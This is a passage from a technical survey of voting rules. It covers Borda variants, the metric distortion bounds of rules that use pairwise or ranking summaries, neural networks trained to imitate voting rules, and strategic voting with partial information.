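Pessimistic points equal the number of rivals the voter ranks lower, so the total is the sum of a candidate's strict counts. Optimistic points also include the tied rivals, so the total is the sum of the weak counts. The averaged total is halfway between them and equals half the sum of the candidate's margins plus a constant. The margins are therefore enough for the averaged version, but not for the other two. For example, suppose one ballot lists only a, leaving everyone else tied below, and another ranks everyone else tied above a. The two ballots cancel in every margin, but under the pessimistic version they give m − 1 points to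 a and 1 point to each rival.

Applied to McCune and McCune's ballots from Minneapolis, the three versions give these scores:

| Version | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8,361 | 7,807 | 7,691 |
| Averaged | 9,018 | 8,839 | 8,888 |
| Optimistic | 9,675 | 9,871 | 10,085 |

Worlobah is last under the pessimistic version and first under the optimistic one, and each version puts a different candidate last.

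The *modified Borda count* bases points on how many candidates a voter ranks. A voter who ranks k candidates gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second and so on, and 0 to the unranked. On any one ballot, every candidate's points differ from their optimistic points by the same amount, so the modified count always elects the same candidate as the optimistic count and would have elected Worlobah. Its appeal is that it encourages voters to rank more candidates, since ranking only one gives that candidate a lead of just 1 point. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) objects to counting some voters more than others and prefers the averaged version, which it credits to Michael Dummett. The names are not standard, and *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) uses "modified Borda count" for a different version that also gives unranked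 candidates zero.

You cannot compute the "untreated" version in the 2025 evaluation from pairwise counts. It gives m, m − 1, ..., 1 points for the ranks and 0 to unranked candidates, so a candidate ranked last on a complete ballot gets 1 point more than one left off. With two candidates, the ballots ab and ba produce a 3–3 tie. If the second voter lists only b, then b wins 3–2, although every pairwise count is the same.

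Conversely, the matrix with one extra column is enough to compute the untreated and pessimistic versions, which give every unranked candidate 0, but not the averaged or optimistic version. Those two depend on the lengths of the ballots that omit a candidate, which the matrix does not record. With four candidates, suppose one voter lists only a and another lists b and then c. Under the averaged version, b beats a by 4 points to 3.5. If the first voter instead lists only b and the second lists a and then c, the matrix stays the same, but a beats b by 4 points to 3.5.

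If every voter ranks the same number of candidates, k, more scoring rules can be computed from pairwise counts. Daugherty and colleagues add a fixed value between 0 and 1 to both sides of a contest for each voter who ties the pair. Unless that value is ½, the resulting table is enough to compute every scoring rule with equal gaps between ranks 1 to k, whatever score the rule gives unranked candidates. With a value of ½, which corresponds to using margins, the table is enough for only the averaged Borda rule and its reverse. They also report that the averaged Borda rule is the only one of these scoring rules that never puts a Condorcet winner last.

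## How good a winner each summary allows

An election office that keeps only the pairwise counts can run minimax or Borda but not IRV, and it may want to know how much worse the winner could be. Measuring this requires a standard for good winners that does not come from any voting rule. In 2015, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proposed one called *metric distortion*.

In the metric model, voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a map of political positions. The space can have any shape, as long as a direct route is never longer than a detour. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest total distance to the voters. The ballots do not reveal the distances, so a rule can pick the wrong candidate. Its *distortion* is the highest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's, over all elections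 and all distances that fit the ballots. A rule that always elected the best candidate would have distortion 1. If the rule picks the winner by lottery, the ratio uses the winner's expected total distance.

### Two candidates and a factor of 3

Suppose one voter casts ab, another casts ba, and the rule elects a. The candidates may be 2 apart, with the first voter halfway between them and the second at b. Then a's total distance from the voters is 1 + 2 = 3, and b's is 1 + 0 = 1. If the rule elects b, we can swap the positions. So no deterministic rule, meaning one that does not use chance, has distortion below 3, even if it uses the full ballots. Tossing a coin gives an expected total distance of 2. If a lottery favours one candidate, we can choose positions that make the other one closer to the voters, which raises the expected distance above 2. So no randomised rule has distortion below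 2.

With two candidates, majority rule achieves the 3. Suppose a share w of the n voters prefer a to b, and a and b are a distance D apart. Each of these supporters is at least D/2 from b, so b's total cost is at least wnD/2. For each of the other voters, a costs at most D more than b, which adds at most (1−w)nD. So a's total cost is at most

1 + 2(1−w)/w = 2/w − 1

times b's. At w = 1/2 this is 3. A Condorcet winner has more than half the voters against every rival, so electing one always keeps the ratio below 3. The difficulty comes from elections without a Condorcet winner.

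### Three elections with the same pairwise counts

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017) proved in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* that no rule using only pairwise information has distortion below 3, even if the rule is randomized. Their argument already works with four voters and three candidates, but gives a smaller lower bound.

| Ballots | Best candidate |
|---|---|
| abc, acb, bca, cba | a |
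| bac, bca, acb, cab | b |
| cab, cba, abc, bac | c |

Every pairwise contest in all three elections is a 2–2 tie. In each election, the two voters who rank the best candidate first are at distance 0 from that candidate and distance 2 from the other two. The other two voters are at distance 1 from every candidate. The best candidate's total distance from the voters is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and each of the others has a total of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6.

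A rule that uses only the pairwise counts must use the same lottery in all three elections. Some candidate wins this lottery with probability at most 1/3. In the election where that candidate is the best, the expected cost is at least 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 14/3, which is 7/3 times the minimum. The same reasoning extends to m candidates when the best one comes first on half the ballots and last on the other half, and the orders of the rest cancel out. The ratio is then at least 3 − 2/m, which approaches 3 as m grows.

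The rank-frequency matrix does distinguish these elections, because the best candidate has half the first places. Electing a randomly chosen voter's favourite picks that candidate with probability 1/2, and the expected ratio is 2.

### The best guarantees by summary

This table compares the lowest distortion that a known rule guarantees with the lowest that remains possible, as of November 2026.

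| Information | Deterministic: achieved | Deterministic: limit | Randomised: achieved | Randomised: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 2m−1 | 2m−1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tournament | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted tournament | 3.8284 | 3.1828 | 3 | 3 |
| Full ballots | 3 | 3 | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |

Researchers have found the best possible guarantee except for deterministic rules on the weighted tournament and randomised rules on full ballots, and the remaining gap for the latter is small. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) gives an overview of these bounds but has no entry for the whole rank-frequency matrix. The matrix's first column is enough to elect a random voter's favourite, which guarantees a metric distortion of at most 3.

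### Counting steps in the tournament

Frank and Lederer give an exact formula for the worst possible ratio when a rule uses only the tournament. The ratio is 1 + 2s, where s is the smallest number such that the winner can reach every rival through a chain of at most s pairwise wins. Copeland's rule always elects a member of the uncovered set, whose members can reach any rival in at most two wins, so its distortion is 5, as Anshelevich and colleagues had already proved in 2015.

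No deterministic tournament rule can improve on 5, because in a three-candidate cycle everyone needs two wins to reach the rival who beats them. Suppose 50 voters cast bca, 50 cast cab and one casts abc. Then a beats b 51–50, b beats c 51–50 and c beats a 100–1. If the rule elects a, the distances could be these:

| Voters | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bca | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 cab | 2 | 2 | 0 |
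| 1 abc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 251 | 151 | 51 |

The cost of electing a is 4.9 times the cost of electing c, and the ratio approaches 5 as the number of voters grows. If the rule elects b or c from this cycle instead, renaming the candidates gives an election in which that choice is equally bad. The weighted tournament would have shown the 100–1 result.

The top cycle has no guarantee that holds for every number of candidates. In the four-candidate tournament discussed earlier, candidate c belongs to the top cycle but reaches b only through a chain of three wins, so the voters' total distance from c can be 7 times the minimum. With m candidates, the chain can have m−1 wins, and the ratio can reach 2m−1.

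Drawing the winner by lottery lowers the limit from 5 to 4. Here s is the average number of wins the drawn candidate needs to reach a rival, taken for the rival where that average is highest. The lottery behind the bipartisan set draws only candidates who can reach everyone in two wins. For any rival, it is also at least as likely to draw someone who beats that rival as someone who loses to them. The average is therefore at most 3/2, which gives a limit of 1 + 2 × 3/2 = 4. Frank and Lederer prove that no tournament rule gets below 4 − 3/m when m is odd, so 4 is the best guarantee that holds for any number of candidates.

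### Weighted tournaments: settled with chance, open without

*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proves that maximal lotteries, the margin-based counterpart of the bipartisan set, reach the limit of 3. A maximal lottery resembles a Condorcet winner in that, for any candidate x, a random voter prefers x to the drawn winner with probability at most 1/2.

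The formula 2/w − 1 is not enough to prove the guarantee, because the lottery may draw a candidate whom very few voters prefer to the best one. The proof instead considers a set of worst-case distances. To construct them, we fix the distance from the best candidate to each of the others, then place every voter as close to the best candidate, and as far from the others, as their ballot allows. If a lottery has a low cost ratio under all these distances, it has a low ratio under all distances.

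Deterministic rules have proved harder. Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that ranked pairs has distortion 3, and proved this for up to four candidates. Goel and colleagues found a counterexample with five candidates. In one version, 11 voters cast abcde, 10 cast debca and 10 cast ecdab. The largest wins are a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, each by 21–10. Ranked pairs accepts these first and must then reject e's 20–11 win over a, which would create a cycle, so a wins.

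| Voters | To a | To b | To c | To d | To e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 abcde | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 debca | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 ecdab | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The distances from the voters then add up to 112 for a and 32 for e, a ratio of 3.5. With longer chains, the ratio rises to 5 for both ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), David Kempe later showed that the distortion of ranked pairs grows in proportion to √m. Copeland's rule therefore has a better guarantee than ranked pairs, even though only ranked pairs uses the sizes of the majorities.

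Goel and colleagues conjectured that no deterministic rule on the weighted tournament could beat 5. Munagala and Wang (2019) disproved this in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* with a rule that guarantees 2 + √5, about 4.236. It elects a candidate who has enough support against each rival, either directly or through one intermediate candidate. In 2025, Charikar and colleagues lowered the guarantee to 3.9312 with a rule called Unblanketed Set, which allows comparisons through a few intermediate candidates. They also proved that no such rule can guarantee less than 3.1128, even with only five candidates, so deterministic rules cannot match maximal lotteries.

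In August 2026, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* narrowed the range from both ends. Its Path-Unblanketed Set rule allows comparisons through chains of any length and guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + 2√2, about 3.8284. The new lower limit, 3.1828, comes from 17 elections with 17 candidates and identical pairwise counts, where each candidate is a poor choice in one of the elections. This is the same idea as in the three elections with tied counts. For five or six candidates, the same rule with a different setting guarantees at most 3.3346.

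### What full ballots add

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that deterministic rules can reach a metric distortion of 3 with full ballots. In 2022, Kizilkaya and Kempe found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns, and each removes a point from their least favourite candidate among those who still have points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

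A short proof shows that this rule has distortion 3. There are n points and n voters, so every voter v removes exactly one point, and each point came from the first place of some voter u. The winner still had points when v chose, so v likes the winner at least as much as u's favourite. If o is the best candidate, the distance from v to the winner is therefore at most the sum of the distances from v to o, from o to u, and from u to u's favourite. The last of these is no longer than the distance from u to o, so v's distance to the winner is at most v's distance to o plus twice u's distance to o. Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so the winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times o's. Computing the rule requires knowing which remaining candidate each voter likes least, and this can change as candidates run out of points.

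The best known guarantee for randomised rules was 3 until 2023, when Charikar and colleagues combined maximal lotteries with a second rule, which elects a random voter's favourite within a version of Munagala and Wang's set. Maximal lotteries come close to 3 only if nearly half the voters stand very close to the best candidate, as in the tied elections above. The second rule does well in that case. Choosing between the two rules at random guarantees 2.753.

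This figure fell quickly in 2026. Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5, and Shah reached 2.1441. Cai, Frank and colleagues then reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). Their rule changes the game behind maximal lotteries so that beating most of the lottery on a voter's ballot counts for more than beating half of it. They credit the main ideas of the analysis to OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin, 2026) still listed 2.1248 as the best guarantee and 2.1126 as the limit.

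### Counts over sets of three or more

Counts over triples are not enough to find the plurality winner, but they lower the randomised guarantee from 3 to 7/3. Cai and colleagues draw the winner from a *stable 2-lottery*, which is the first player's best lottery in a two-player game. The first player draws two candidates from a lottery, the second names one candidate, and a random voter picks a favourite among the three. The rule needs only the number of times each candidate is the favourite within each triple.

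No rule using triples can do better. The tied elections above do not prove this, because their best candidate is never in the middle of a triple. Cai and colleagues therefore place that candidate first on a quarter of the ballots and, on the rest, above each rival independently with probability 1/3. The rivals are in random order. With two rivals, the best candidate comes first with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, second with probability 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3, and last with probability 1/3, so all six orders of every triple are equally common.

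To make the rivals far from the voters on average, we put the first quarter of the voters at the same point as the best candidate and at distance 2 from every other candidate. The other voters are at distance 1 from the best candidate and everyone they rank above that candidate, and at distance 3 from everyone they rank below. The best candidate's average distance from the voters is 3/4. Two thirds of the other voters rank any given rival above the best candidate, so each rival's average distance is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3) = 7/4, which is 7/3 times the best candidate's. With sets of four, the best possible guarantee is 11/5, and a related lottery achieves it.

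Charikar and colleagues (2025) give a deterministic rule whose guarantee approaches 3 as the sets grow. They connect this question to training language models on human feedback, in which people compare two outputs or rank a few at a time.

### Scoring rules

Plurality and Borda have distortion 2m−1, so their guarantees worsen with every added candidate. Here are two elections with 100 voters and ten candidates.

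- Under plurality, a has 11 first places, and the other nine candidates share 89, with at most 10 each.
- Under Borda, 11 voters rank a first and b last, and 89 rank b first and a second. Candidate a wins by 811 points to 801.

In both elections, the 11 voters can stand halfway between a and b, and the other 89 at b. The remaining eight candidates stand at b in the first election and at a in the second. The voters' total distance is then 11 + 89 × 2 = 189 to a and 11 to b, so the ratio is about 17. The limit of 19 follows from the formula 2/w − 1, because under either rule at least 1/m of the voters prefer the winner to any given rival.

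Borda uses only pairwise counts, and the Path-Unblanketed Set rule uses the same counts to guarantee a distortion of at most 3.8284 for any number of candidates, so Borda's large loss comes from the rule and not from the summary. In *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, Skowron and Elkind (2017) proved that the distortion of every scoring rule, whatever points it assigns, grows without limit with the number of candidates m, at a rate of at least √(log m). They also found a scoring rule that does slightly better than plurality and Borda. The distortion of IRV also grows, but no faster than log m.

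### What the measure assumes

Metric distortion adds up the voters' distances, so it assumes that distances can be compared between voters. Goel and colleagues take this for granted. Anyone who rejects such comparisons has no reason to accept the resulting ranking of rules. The model also assumes that voters rank candidates exactly by distance. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) lets voters sometimes depart from this order and finds that plurality's distortion still grows in proportion to m.

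The guarantees depend on the triangle inequality. If each voter's utilities only have to add up to 1, the distortion of even the best deterministic rule grows like m². Cai and colleagues reply that relying on the guarantees doesn't require believing in a particular map of voters' and candidates' political positions, because a rule with low distortion does reasonably well on every map that fits the ballots.

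The worst cases are also unusual elections. In several of the examples above, a large group of voters stands exactly at the best candidate while everyone else is nearly indifferent. Frank and Lederer generated elections from 14 random models, with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and up to 201 voters, and computed the worst ratio for each election. For the five randomised rules they tested, the averages were mostly between 2 and 2.5. The two lotteries with guarantees of 4 and 3 performed almost identically. Results were similar when the candidates were the songs most played on Spotify in 2017 and the voters were countries. The likely loss is smaller than even these figures, because they are based on the least favourable distances that fit each set of ballots.

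Distortion also depends on how the candidates are chosen. Borda and plurality have the same worst-case distortion. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) instead assumes that candidates are a random sample of the voters. Borda's expected distortion then stays below a constant however many candidates run, while plurality's does not.

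## Neural networks trained to imitate voting rules from each summary

Someone who has only a table may guess a rule's winner correctly most of the time, even when the table does not always determine that winner. For example, the tournament does not always determine the minimax winner. With three candidates and a large number of voters who rank at random, however, a Condorcet winner exists with probability 0.912, and minimax elects that candidate. Otherwise the majorities almost always form a cycle, and each candidate is equally likely to have the mildest defeat and win, so a guess is right one time in three. Guessing from the tournament alone therefore succeeds in 0.912 + 0.088/3, or about 94%, of these elections.

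Such figures are hard to calculate when there are many candidates, but a neural network can estimate them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until its outputs match a set of examples.

### Eight rules and four inputs

Matone and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 32 combinations of a voting rule and an input. The inputs were the rank-frequency matrix, the tournament, the weighted tournament, and all three combined. The training set had 100,000 elections, each with 11 candidates and 44 voters who ranked them at random. Each network had about 100,000 parameters and was trained to output the rule's lottery over the candidates, which gives a sole winner probability 1 and tied winners equal probabilities.

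The loss adds up the absolute differences between the two lotteries' probabilities for each candidate, and the published figures match this sum divided by 11. If the rule elects one candidate and the network gives that candidate probability p, the loss is 2(1−p)/11. It ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 0.182 for a completely wrong one, and a network that ignores the ballots scores about 0.165.

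The table below gives the percentage of random test elections in which the network gave the winner the highest probability. It covers only elections with a single winner. Random guessing would score about 9%. Bold figures mark the inputs that determine the rule's winner.

| Rule | Rank-frequency matrix | Tournament | Weighted tournament | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | **99.9** | 35.5 | 28.9 | **99.7** |
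| Borda | **8.6** | 82.6 | **93.4** | **84.4** |
| Copeland | 55.2 | **100** | **8.7** | **100** |
| Minimax | 72.0 | 90.2 | **79.0** | **91.3** |
| Schulze | 71.9 | 90.3 | **73.5** | **91.4** |
| Black | 76.7 | 86.6 | **8.8** | **88.0** |
| Ranked pairs | 10.2 | 81.4 | **10.2** | **67.0** |
| IRV | 11.8 | 44.6 | 11.8 | 10.6 |

The weighted tournament determines Black's rule, since the rule needs only the margins. Matone and colleagues leave this question as a challenge.

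### Networks that fail with enough information

The input determines the rule's winner in 16 of the 32 cases. The networks scored above 99% in four of these cases and did no better than guessing in four others, so a low score is not evidence that a table lacks the information. Borda is the clearest example. Its winner can be found from the rank-frequency matrix by computing eleven weighted sums and choosing the largest, yet the network given this matrix was right only 8.6% of the time.

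Some of these networks had apparently learned to name the same candidate every time. The IRV network that read the rank-frequency matrix was right in 11.8% of random elections, with a loss of 0.159. Always putting the whole lottery on one candidate would give a loss of 0.160 at that accuracy. On single-peaked elections the same network was never right, and its loss was the maximum, 0.182. Training can easily produce this behavior. When a network has found nothing useful in its input, it minimizes expected loss by putting the whole lottery on the most frequent winner, and alphabetical tie-breaking makes some candidate win slightly more often.

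For seven of the eight rules, the network did better with the tournament than with the weighted tournament, although the tournament can be computed from the weighted one. A likely reason is that the network must detect majorities from small differences in the weighted tournament. With 44 random ballots, the share of voters who prefer x to y falls between 0.42 and 0.58 about two thirds of the time. The tournament gives the majority result directly as 0, ½ or 1.

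### Networks that come close without enough information

Networks given only the tournament found the minimax and Schulze winners about 90% of the time, although neither rule can be computed from it. Adding the other two tables raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The tournament always identifies a Condorcet winner if there is one, and when there isn't, the candidates with many pairwise wins are still the most likely to win.

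Voting rules agree more often than the counterexamples in earlier sections might suggest. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, compared rules on 10,000 random elections with up to 5 candidates and 55 voters. Black's rule and Copeland's rule chose exactly the same winners in 90.6% of the elections, and Borda and Copeland did so in 85.7%. A network that had learned Copeland's rule perfectly would therefore score about 90% on those elections if it were tested as an imitation of Black's rule.

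Training cannot close the remaining gap in accuracy. For example, the two eleven-voter elections with the same positional and pairwise matrices have different IRV winners, so a network of any size that sees only these matrices will get at least one of them wrong.

The size of the gap depends on the test elections. Single-peaked elections where no pairing ends in a tie always have a Condorcet winner, so the tournament is enough to compute the winner under every Condorcet-consistent rule. The tournament networks were right in at least 99% of single-peaked elections for Copeland, minimax, Schulze, Black and ranked pairs. For IRV they were right in only 55.5%, because IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner early.

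Matone and colleagues also tested the networks on 6,945 sets of real rankings from the PrefLib collection, without retraining them.

| Rule and input | Random elections | Real rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze, tournament | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Schulze, weighted tournament | 73.5% | 28.1% |
| Borda, tournament | 82.6% | 89.5% |
| Borda, weighted tournament | 93.4% | 61.1% |
| Borda, all three | 84.4% | 40.0% |

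The paper describes the networks that read all three tables as adapting very effectively to new kinds of election. That is fair for plurality and Copeland, which stayed above 90%, but not for Borda. Real majorities are often much larger than those in random elections, so the weighted tournament probably contained numbers unlike any in the training set. The unweighted tournament, by contrast, has the same three possible entries in every election.

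### Networks that read every ballot

Full ballots determine the result of every voting rule, so missing information can't explain the mistakes of a network that reads them. *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) used networks with about 10 million parameters, and three of its four designs gave the same answer whatever order the ballots came in. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) used a network that represents voters and candidates as points joined by lines. Each line carries the score a voter's ranking gives to a candidate. By design, the network treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

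| Input | Candidates in the test | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Minimax | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ballot, best 2021 network | 2 to 29 | 100% | 99% | 83% | 80% | – |
| Every ballot, 2026 network | 20 | 92% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 49% |
| Best of the four table inputs | 11 | 99.9% | 93% | 100% | 91% | 45% |

Matone and colleagues conclude that a much smaller network can do as well or better when given the right table. The elections differed in size, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the result for Copeland is hard to dismiss. The tournament already records the winner of each pairwise contest, so the network only has to add up each candidate's wins.

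IRV was the hardest rule for both groups that tried it. Matone and colleagues link this to the fact that none of their tables determines the IRV winner. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the 2026 network received every ballot and still got half the elections wrong. Under IRV, a one-vote difference in an early round can change the winner, which may be difficult for a network to copy.

Anil and Bao's networks did better on real data than on random elections. On film ratings, sushi preferences and puzzle rankings, they matched all five rules tested, including Kemeny's, at least 96% of the time. Anil and Bao still caution against relying on such networks before someone has studied their worst cases.

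### Matching winners and breaking axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou asked whether networks that match a rule's winners also share its basic properties. They trained three kinds of network on plurality, Borda and Copeland, with up to 77 voters and 7 candidates. To test neutrality, they renamed the candidates in 50 random ways and counted a failure if, after any renaming, the network did not choose the same candidates under their new names. One network chose exactly the plurality winners in 95.4% of elections but failed the neutrality test in 19.5%.

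A single mistake in 50 fails the test. If this network's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass only about 9% of the time (0.954 to the power 50). It passed 80.5% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster in certain elections, presumably the close ones. Plurality, however, never fails the test.

Any network that reads one of the three tables treats all voters alike, because the tables do not record who cast which ballot. It may still not treat all candidates alike, a property called neutrality. For example, a network that always names the same candidate violates neutrality completely. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's tests, adding copies of elections with the candidates renamed to the training data did not reliably help. Averaging the network's answers over every possible renaming of the candidates guarantees neutrality, but with five candidates this means running the network 120 times.

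A network trained on one voting rule can also agree more often with another. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe an experiment by Burka and colleagues with three candidates and seven voters, in which a network trained on plurality matched plurality 86% of the time and Borda 95%.

A perfect score on an axiom can be misleading too. Matone and colleagues retrained their networks to satisfy *participation*, which requires that no voter gets a better result by abstaining. On 1,056 random elections, the Copeland network given all three tables showed no violations and followed Copeland's rule closely, with a loss of 0.005. But Copeland's rule itself sometimes violates participation, so the network must either depart from the rule in some elections or violate participation in some elections outside the sample. The Borda network given the weighted tournament also had no violations, but its loss rose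 from 0.009 to 0.162. That is close to the loss of a network that ignores the ballots, which would satisfy participation only because no vote could change its result.

An and Du (2026) also warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a network can match a rule's outcomes on typical elections without satisfying the rule's axioms. Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei (2026) avoid this problem in *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond* by having the computer search only among scoring rules. The resulting rule is a short, readable list of points, and the rank-frequency matrix is enough to compute its winners exactly.

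Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, gave the same three tables to networks that choose committees. The networks learned to pick the committee that violates the fewest of 13 axioms, rather than to imitate a known rule. With seven candidates, they violated an axiom in 1.7% of checks on average, against 2.1% for Borda, the best of the existing rules, and 0.9% for the best possible committees. They violated *Dummett's condition* more often, in 6.1% of cases, while a proportional form of IRV never did. This condition says that if a large enough group of voters all rank the same few candidates at the top, in any order, those candidates must be elected. The tables don't always show whether such a group exists. For example, the ballots abcd and dcba produce the same tables as acbd and dbca, but the voter who ranks a first has b second in the first pair of ballots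 and c second in the other.

### What a strategic voter can do with a summary

A summary can also help a voter decide whether to cast a false ballot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2025), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 networks to play a single voter in elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Each network chose a ballot after receiving its voter's value for each candidate and one kind of information about everyone's honest ballots. They compared the voter's gain over an honest ballot with the gain of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for language models, which compares the model's ballot with every other ballot it could have cast.

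The eight rules were plurality, IRV, Borda, Black, minimax, Split Cycle, Stable Voting and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score.

| What the voter saw | Where a false ballot paid off |
|---|---|
| Tournament | All eight rules |
| Order of the margins by size | About as useful as the margins for Borda and Black |
| Margins | Little better than the tournament, except for Borda and Black |
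| First-place counts | Plurality, and some other rules with three candidates. With six, only plurality and perhaps Borda |
| Order of the first-place counts | Plurality, about as well as with the counts |
| Winners under honest voting | IRV, with 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Little or nothing for minimax and Split Cycle |

These results come from two of the three models that generated the elections. In the third, which placed voters and candidates as points in a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. None of the networks saw the whole rank-frequency matrix.

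Holliday and colleagues point out that information sufficient to find the honest winner may not show who would win after a false ballot. Consider these two elections under minimax:

- 3 abc, 1 cba, 5 bca and 4 cab, where a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 7
- 4 abc, 1 cba, 6 bca and 4 cab, where a beats b by 1, b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 7

The order of the margins is the same in both elections, and b wins both. If the cba voter casts cab instead, a's win over b grows to 3. In the first election b and c then tie, which this voter prefers, while in the second b still wins. A voter who knows only the order of the margins can't tell the two elections apart, but can safely cast the false ballot because it doesn't lead to a worse result in either. Partial information can therefore be nearly as useful to a manipulator as the full table.

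IRV resisted manipulation by voters with limited information well, even though an ideal manipulator can exploit it more than some of the other rules. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. Borda was among the easiest to exploit, as was Black's rule, which sometimes relies on Borda scores. Plurality was also easy to manipulate, and opinion polls publish the kind of first-place counts that voters need to do so.
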